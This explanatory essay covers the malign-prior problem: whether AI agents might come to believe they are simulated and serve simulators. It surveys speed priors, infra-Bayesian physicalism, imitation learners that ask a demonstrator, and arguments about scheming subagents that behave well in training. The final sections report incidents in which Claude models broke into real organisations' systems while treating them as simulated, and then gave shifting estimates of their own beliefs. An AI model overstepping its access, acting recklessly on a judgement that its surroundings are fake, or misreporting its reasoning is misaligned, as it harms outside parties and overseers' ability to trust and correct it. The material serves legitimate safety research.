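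Taylor's argument doesn't require the program to be about aliens. Reasoning of this kind may be the best way to predict people when computing time is limited. The program would then get a high weight because it predicts well, and its conclusions about zoos would come with it. Lowering the weight of explicit simulations would not remove the suspicion, which would be part of the agent's most probable world-model.

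In another discussion of speed priors, Cohen argued that honest programs can use the same method. A program could briefly search for a fast approximation of an honest world-model and then use whatever it found, and its description would be only slightly longer than the honest model's. An opponent answered that reasoners would choose among fast programs better than the speed prior does, so the evidence would still favour the reasoners. Whether the reasoners get more weight than the honest programs depends on how much computation their reasoning takes, and neither side had a figure for that.

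Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, made a related argument about fast programs. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search briefly for a good method and then use it. Because searching also takes time, the fastest program overall might use a method that wastes some computation, perhaps on pursuing goals other than solving the problem.

A much harsher penalty might work better. Taylor reports Christiano's suggestion that neural networks are probably harmless if every computing step needs a separately set parameter. A computation of 10⁶⁰ steps would then need about 10⁶⁰ parameters, whereas the variant speed prior penalizes it by only 200 bits. But the harsher penalty also rules out any program that computes the base world in detail. The survey *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* adds that it isn't clear how directly speed priors for Turing machines apply to neural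 networks.

### Removing the output rule

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, thinks the universal prior gets too much of the blame. In her view, the problem requires three things, which an agent with a speed prior can also have: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated directly in terms of the agent's own inputs and outputs, and enough reasoning power to work out who might be running simulations and what they want.

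She illustrates the second ingredient with a story. A highly intelligent being wakes up in a circle of wizards, who have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws, and the idea of a simulation doesn't explain them any better. But it also wants to know why it is this being and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. A simulation explains this very well, because simulators would be especially interested in the being's point of view. It concludes that it is in a simulation and starts to serve the simulators.

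Kosoy argues that any powerful agent needs a preference for simplicity, and that a defence that relies on the agent not being smart enough to think about simulators will fail once the agent improves. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), which she wrote with Alexander Appel, therefore develops a theory without the second ingredient. In this theory, a hypothesis describes the physical world and the results of computations, but not where the agent's camera is.

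The agent instead uses knowledge of its own program to find itself in the world. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* works out which computations the physical world carries out under a given hypothesis. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain program outputs 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, a lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. Under another, the lamp is on either way. Changing the program's output would change the lamp only under the first hypothesis, so only that hypothesis describes a world that runs the program.

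Under this test, the world contains the agent with a given history if the physical world would have to be different if the agent's program chose a different action after that history. The reward belongs to these runs of the program, wherever they occur, so the hypothesis needs no bits to locate a keyboard.

The test works only if the agent is uncertain about the results of computations, including its own future choices. An agent that was sure of every result would conclude that all programs are always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across the set.

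Physicalism removes the advantage a simulation hypothesis gets from data that are easy to find, but not the advantage it gets from simple laws. Suppose the base world needs 500 bits for its laws and starting conditions and 300 for its output rule, while an outer world needs 550 and 100. The simulation hypothesis is 150 bits shorter with output rules but 50 bits longer without them. In the earlier example, however, simulation C needed 400 bits for its laws and starting conditions and 390 to find the machine and the agent's inputs. Removing those 390 bits and the base world's 300 increases C's lead from 10 bits to 100.

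Making hypotheses about physics rather than inputs should also increase the number of bits needed to specify some departures. Adding "once the camera picture goes completely black, every reward is 1" to a hypothesis about inputs takes only a few bits. A hypothesis about physics needs a much longer description of that moment, because a black picture in one particular camera has no special place in the laws of nature. Kosoy and Appel estimate that specifying such an exception would take about as many bits as the agent's own source code. These extra bits aren't needed if simulators decide for themselves when to depart, because their decision follows from the outer world's laws.

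### What physicalism has and has not proved

Kosoy and Appel prove several properties of the bridge transform. They also show that the physicalist calculation gives each policy the same expected loss as the usual calculation if the environment is separate from the agent and responds only to the agent's actions. The result also holds for an agent with access to a computer, as long as its programs aren't entangled with the agent's choices.

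These results don't concern simulators. Kosoy and Appel believe that attacks by simulators remain possible but that the hypotheses behind them are no longer overwhelmingly likely compared with the truth. They haven't proved this, and they have no bound on how quickly a physicalist agent learns. They also suspect that two physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, which would prevent an AI from believing in simulators when its user has no reason to, but they haven't proved that either. The post's mathematics covers only finite sets and a finite lifetime, and it doesn't include a physicalist version of the universal prior.

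AIXI also has no obvious physicalist version, because it is uncomputable and so has no source code for the bridge transform to detect. An ordinary agent could in principle learn to reason like a physicalist, but the hypothesis it would need contains the physicalist agent's source code. If that agent is highly intelligent, the hypothesis has a very low prior weight.

Christiano accepted that removing output rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but doubted that this was enough, because he thought they would keep the advantage they gain by concentrating on important decisions. Kosoy replied that once the output rules are gone, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and asked what simulators could explain about those. If, for example, a simulation accounted for the exact strength of the electromagnetic force because simulators happen to like worlds with that value, she thinks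 the agent would be right to take the simulation seriously. This is a good reply against simulators whose only advantage is that their data are easy to find, but the numbers for simulation C show that simpler outer laws could also explain something.

Kosoy regards the *monotonicity principle* as the strongest objection to the theory. Under this principle, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, so destroying everything is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering can never make things worse. This conflicts with what most people value.

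The loss functions that Kosoy and Appel suggest satisfy the principle by counting only the best-off copy of the agent. In the room, this could give simulators more influence. Suppose a hypothesis contains both the physical and the simulated room from the first greeting example, and both copies of the agent make the same choice because they have the same history. An agent that gives each room half the weight expects 0.85 from the greeting and 0.8 from a plain summary. An agent that counts only the better-off copy expects 1 from the greeting.

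A year after the post, Kosoy reported that she had made little progress on the theory's open problems but had found no new faults. The list of problems now has a note that there seem to be ways around the monotonicity principle, and Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version of the theory without it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian methods with standard ones on worst-case performance, which is a separate matter from how an agent locates itself in the world.

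### Asking when the leading models disagree

A commenter on Taylor's post divided the problem into two parts. The true hypothesis needs a weight roughly comparable to those of the simulators' hypotheses, and the agent needs a safe way to act while it is unsure which hypothesis is right. Physicalism is an attempt at the first part. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) offers a method for the second.

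One proposed agent imitates a person, the demonstrator, instead of maximising reward. It keeps a set of models of what the demonstrator would do. Because promises of reward don't affect it, simulators could influence it only through predictions of the demonstrator's actions.

The agent ranks its models by posterior weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on. For a fixed small number α, it keeps the model in place n if

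$$w_n\ \ge\ \alpha\,(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)$$

For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the models it kept assigns to that action, and takes the action with that probability. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act:

$$P(\text{ask})=1-\sum_{a}\ \min_{\pi\ \text{kept}}\ \pi(a)$$

Suppose the agent keeps two models of the demonstrator. One expects the demonstrator to answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the other expects 60% and 40%. The agent uses the lower probability for each answer, so it answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 10% of the time. If one of its models is true, the agent is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be.

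Suppose that in the earlier case of the first program for a powerful new machine, the agent has an expert to imitate. The true model predicts an honest program, and a simulation that has matched the expert for a year predicts one that serves the simulators. If the agent keeps both models, the lowest probability either model gives each program is 0, so the agent asks the expert. The expert writes the honest program, and the simulation's weight falls to 0.

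If the true model has dropped out and the agent keeps only the simulation, the lowest probability that any remaining model gives the simulators' program is 1, so the agent writes the program without asking the demonstrator. It doesn't learn from the mistake either, because it updates its weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. Another simulation that predicted a different program could still cause a disagreement, but several simulations that predicted the same program would not.

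### How low the threshold has to be

With only these two models, the true model stays in the set as long as the simulation's weight is no more than 1/α − 1 times the true model's weight. A year of identical predictions doesn't change that ratio, so α has to be small enough to allow for the gap in the prior. If the prior favors the simulation by 10 bits, α can be at most 1/1,025, and at 30 bits it has to be below one in a billion.

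Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\text{truth})}$$

where w(truth) is its prior weight. If this is one in a thousand and α is one in a million, the probability is at least 99.9%. A second theorem limits how often the agent asks. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

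$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\ \le\ \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w(\text{truth})}+12\right)$$

This lets the agent keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, if θ_t is 1/√t, the cubes have a finite sum and the agent asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The bound includes the factor 1/α³, so lowering α by 10 bits to allow for a more probable simulation raises the bound by a factor of about a billion.

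The agent did far better than the bound when Cohen and colleagues tested it on a simple case, a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The agent had 3¹² (531,441) models of her habits, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked her about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem allows the sum of cubes to reach about 2 × 10⁵⁰. None of these models was designed to agree with the travel agent for a long time and then disagree.

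Cohen and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator could act alone for the first N steps, which would usually raise the weight of the truth before the agent takes over. They note that this hardly helps when many models have similar weights and each disagrees with the truth at only one step, a different one for each model. Each step then rules out only one model, so the truth gains little weight. Simulations with different departure dates are like this, and those that depart after step N lose no weight relative to the truth during the training.

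Another of their theorems is that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the agent, provided the truth remains in the set. The bound is very weak. With the numbers from the restaurant example and only 1,000 steps, it is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is exactly zero or has more than a billion billion zeros after the decimal point.

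The agent's designers have to choose α without knowing the prior weight of the truth, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on estimating that weight. All the theorems also assume that some model in the class matches the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but leave this for later research.

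Kosoy sees a dilemma for any method of this kind. If the agent stops for every small disagreement, it will always be stopping, but if it ignores models below some threshold, it may ignore the truth, because simulators with much shorter output rules could have astronomically more weight than the true model. She expects thresholds to become useful once physicalism has removed that advantage. Christiano estimated that the honest hypothesis has to come within about 30 bits of its rivals before the method can work.

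The commenter who divided the problem into two parts suggested an alternative to asking. An agent that learns a person's goals by watching them could give little importance to times about which its leading models disagree. It would then learn only the person's goals for the period before the simulations diverge, such as staying healthy and keeping options open. These intermediate goals might be enough to guide the agent safely through that period. To learn them, though, the agent would still have to keep the true model among its leading models, because otherwise it wouldn't notice where the period ends.

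## Whether trained systems hold such beliefs

AIXI can give weight to every computable world because it is a theoretical agent that nobody has to run. A machine that someone could build considers far fewer hypotheses, lacks the memory for an exact model of a universe, and may not store weighted hypotheses at all.

### Induction with a cut-off

The computable substitute for the universal prior discussed in the debate over simulators limits the length and running time of programs. It treats every string of N bits as a program, gives all 2^N strings equal weight, and stops any program that needs more than T steps to make a prediction. If a predictor P* reads only the first K bits of its string, the other N − K bits make no difference, so 2^(N−K) strings run P* and together have 2^(−K) of the total weight. The substitute therefore still favours short programs, even though it weights all strings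 equally.

The mixture M gives any data at least this share of the probability that P* gives them. In bits,

$$-\log_2 M(x_{1:n})\ \le\ -\log_2 P^{*}(x_{1:n})+K$$

Each side measures a predictor's total loss on the first n observations. However large n is, the mixture's loss never exceeds that of P* by more than K bits. The universal prior has the same guarantee, but here P* must fit within the limits on length and time. The choice of universal computer matters about as much as before, provided the translated programs still fit within those limits.

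The cut-off excludes the true environment. An exact computation of our universe takes far too many steps for any practical T, so the base world has no weight and the theorem that the agent's forecasts approach the truth no longer applies. The mixture is now guaranteed to do well only relative to the best approximation that can be computed within T steps. A defender of the method accepted this because most of science outside particle physics also consists of approximations. A critic answered that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity, not by the complexity of the shortcuts they use to work out its consequences. The critic also asked why, if the programs aren't meant to describe reality, anyone should expect them to generalise well or to have no goals of their own.

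The same limit rules out simulators whose whole world a program has to compute, because the program would have to run until life evolves, which takes at least as long as computing a universe. It doesn't rule out a program that only reasons about simulators, like the one Jessica Taylor described, if the reasoning takes little enough computation.

A program that is itself a learner can also survive, and it outweighs a direct model of the operator when its built-in assumptions save more bits than its own program takes. Suppose the shortest fast model of the operator takes 50,000 bits. A general learning program takes 2,000 bits, and its assumptions suit human behaviour so well that the same model takes only 45,000 bits inside it. The learner then loses at most 47,000 bits to its length and early errors, so it ends up with at least 2³⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the direct model. If its assumptions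 were no better than the outer prior's, the model would still take 50,000 bits inside it, and the learner could be 2,000 bits behind.

One side of the debate thought that a learner that runs a model is almost never the shortest way to implement that model. The other replied that many learners are much shorter than a description of a moderately complex world. Both statements can be true, because the first doesn't account for how much better the learner's assumptions might be.

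To act like Christiano's civilisations, an inner learner would also need a goal, some idea of where its predictions go, and a reason to wait for an important prediction. The error bound doesn't exclude such a learner, since one that is almost always right stays within K bits. But the cut-off doesn't make one likely either.

### From programs to neural networks

A neural network computes its output from its input and a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters amounts to a program with limited length, time and memory, so Bayesian learning over all the settings resembles cut-off induction. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an upper bound on the prediction error of such a learner. The bound holds even when the new data come from a different distribution than the training data.

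Engineers instead train networks with gradient descent, which starts from one setting and makes many small changes, each of which should improve the predictions. A critic argues in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* that this local search is a completely different learning algorithm, and doubts that the Bayesian account explains why networks generalise.

A Bayes mixture gives the simulation hypothesis weight from the start, even if no part of the agent has worked out what the hypothesis implies. Gradient descent keeps only one setting of the network's parameters at a time, and the network need not contain a list of world-models with a probability for each. The hypothesis can therefore affect a trained network only if the network represents it or arrives at it by reasoning.

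### Whether an imitator would contain a schemer

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an imitation learner, which predicts what a person would do and then does it, probably wouldn't contain a schemer. Training pushes the learner to imitate people accurately, and no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a learner that did would be a very poor imitation.

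Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including Christiano's, which they name after Descartes' worry that a demon might be feeding him his experiences. They reply to Christiano, as Cohen had earlier done with numbers, that a program that picks important worlds directly should be shorter than one containing intelligent beings who pick them. They point out that intelligence alone doesn't lead anyone to take up a scheme that takes many resources and whose success they can't verify. The beings also have no advantage in specifying the location, since they too have to pick out the right spot on Earth.

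Christiano's answer, that a scan for beacons might be shorter than a definition of an important world, still applies. Cohen and Hutter add that if the demon were the simplest explanation, we should believe in one ourselves. That argument is less convincing, because we know that a reasoner is part of its world, and a prior over programs does not include that fact.

Cohen and Hutter's answer to another argument is more relevant to real networks. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training could produce a subagent, a goal-directed program inside the network, that behaves well in training in order to pursue its own goal later. Such a subagent has to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs in training affect how its parameters change, and that its later outputs will affect the outside world. Cohen and Hutter object that nothing in the subagent's experience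 supports these beliefs. It has never seen its choices change anything outside the network's computation, so a simpler world-model, in which its world ends when the computation does, fits its experience just as well.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could survive training. While it waits, its only useful job is to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates a person. A constant "yes" could do that, so gradient descent should gradually repurpose the subagent's parameters. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because in some designs the subagent and the imitating part share parameters.

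A stronger reply than Christiano's, which doesn't depend on beings in other universes, is that people are hard to predict, and a program that reasons better than the training procedure around it might predict them better than any plain description of human behaviour the procedure could find. Training would then favour the reasoner over the honest imitation. In a forum debate about this, one participant noted that gradient descent is simple to describe but takes a lot of computation to run, so a network that uses much less computation for its predictions than its training used couldn't run a rival procedure of that kind. The other answered that an inner reasoner needn't work like gradient descent and would add little to the computation needed to emulate a brain, so only an extreme penalty on computation would exclude it. This makes a hidden reasoner more plausible than Cohen and Hutter allow,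 but it doesn't explain where the reasoner would get its goal or its beliefs about Earth, which is what their objections are about.

Critics have also questioned the simple argument. Nobody has data on what a person would do after suddenly gaining power over everyone else, so a faithful imitation of a person with that power might not be reassuring. A pure imitator also lacks a person's ability to keep learning without a teacher, and if designers add that ability, the system may gradually become less like the people it first imitated.

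Cohen and Hutter exclude long-term planning agents trained with reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible, and consider those agents dangerous. Today's leading language models don't fit either description neatly, because they first learn to predict human text and are then trained with reinforcement learning.

### Real systems that models described as simulated

The nearest measurements come from tests of such models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude language models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that the exercise environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access open. At the time, the company said that the models had mostly taken the real systems for parts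 of the exercise, and that this was arguably reasonable.

Anthropic soon became less sure. In late August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) listed as an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed. It had also found a fourth incident. The table shows what each model took the real systems to be.

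| Model | What it took the systems to be | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mostly a simulation | Its reasoning treated 72% of the outputs it received as simulated and 1% as real, and left the question aside for 27% |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of replays |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | 89% of its answers called the company real, and 75% claimed authorisation |
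| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | None of its reasoning mentioned a simulation, and 79% of its answers called the machines purpose-built |

Only two of the four models, then, described real systems as simulated. The other two were wrong about permission or ownership.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each output from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding history. These copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. For the internal research model, the same test gave 66%, compared with 31% in its own reasoning while it was deciding whether the internet was real.

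These gaps probably overstate the bias. The separate copies answered a direct question, while the original model only mentioned the matter when it came up. The copies also hadn't seen the history, which included a statement that there was no internet access. Suppose an output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. An observer who starts at even odds should become 80% confident that the system is real, but one who starts 99% confident that it is simulated should be only 4% confident that it is real. After five such independent outputs, the second observer should be 91% confident that it is real.

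The observer can resist this conclusion by supposing, as the internal research model did, that someone has copied the entire internet. Such evidence does not count against a perfect copy, or against an exact simulation of the operator's room. The weight of this hypothesis therefore depends on how plausible such a copy was before the evidence, and it was not very plausible for a cybersecurity exercise.

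Other results are harder to explain as Bayesian updating. Anthropic reported in July that Mythos 5 took the year on the systems, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged, although the year was correct. Researchers later paused the record and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting this peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to its plan, then fell to near zero as it saw more signs that the systems were real. The share jumped back to about 40% after the record was condensed a second time, although condensing adds no evidence about the world. It also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, but who reads the answer shouldn't affect a posterior weight.

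Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity. Using one tool, it found that words such as "probably" were active at 11.6% of positions when the model called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. A second tool describes the activity in writing, and in 44 of 234 cases where the model called the environment simulated, the description indicated a real environment. This tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats both results as weak evidence. Language models did much of the grading in the assessment, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check every judgement by hand. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

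### A stated belief is not a posterior weight

Even a sincere statement that "this is a simulation" differs from the simulated-reward hypothesis, which is about which process will produce the agent's next reward and how that reward depends on what the agent does. Anthropic's researchers asked mainly whether the systems were real and whether anyone might come to harm. A model could be certain that it was in a test but have no view about its reward and no desire for it. It could also have a view about its reward and never mention it.

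A Bayesian agent changes its action when the weight it gives the hypothesis crosses a threshold. Mythos 5's actions were less closely tied to what it said. Researchers replayed the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the environment was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Either its confidence never crossed the relevant threshold, or what it said about the environment wasn't guiding its choice.

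Explicit statements about whether a situation is real can change behaviour, though. When the researchers added an unambiguous line stating that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The internal research model, replayed from the point where it had recognised a real company, stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated, and 14% of the time with a neutral opening. These results show that words placed in the model's reasoning can control its behaviour, but not that the model had stored a probability and was acting on it.

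### A suspicion that is usually right

Developers train and test language models in artificial environments, with fake websites, invented companies and other programs playing the part of people. A model that suspects it is in a simulation during this training or testing is correct. Its suspicion doesn't depend on a short program for an alien world, because people on Earth build these environments and the model can learn from experience that its surroundings are often artificial.

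The July review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model broke into a real organisation. A model that always assumed its targets belonged to the exercise would have been wrong in those six, or about one run in 23,500. That assumption is very accurate as a forecast, but it is a poor basis for action when a mistake harms somebody outside the exercise. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. At 5%, going ahead makes sense only if the benefit in a simulation is more than a nineteenth of the harm in reality. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%, or less.

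When a model is right that it is in a simulation, later tests also become difficult to interpret. Anthropic built an artificial version of the exercise and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, while the rates for seven other Claude models ranged from 12% to 39%. In every harmful run, Mythos 5's reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs, and in the rest it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, acted harmfully in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they described the environment as simulated.

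The whole exercise was artificial, so the models were right whenever they called part of it fake. Some of the messages that were supposed to come from people were written by a language model and read that way. A model that notices this and becomes less cautious may be reasoning well, and the test can't show what it would do after making the same judgement about a real system. The original incidents are informative because they took place in real environments.

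Anthropic also searched the training of Mythos 5 for episodes in which the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and therefore treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. About 0.025% of reinforcement-learning episodes fit this description, mostly computer tasks with fake websites or applications. In some of these tasks, a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. These episodes come closest to the simulated-reward hypothesis, because their reward depended on what happened in an artificial environment. But Anthropic counted what the model said about its surroundings, which doesn't show whether the model had any belief about what produced its reward.
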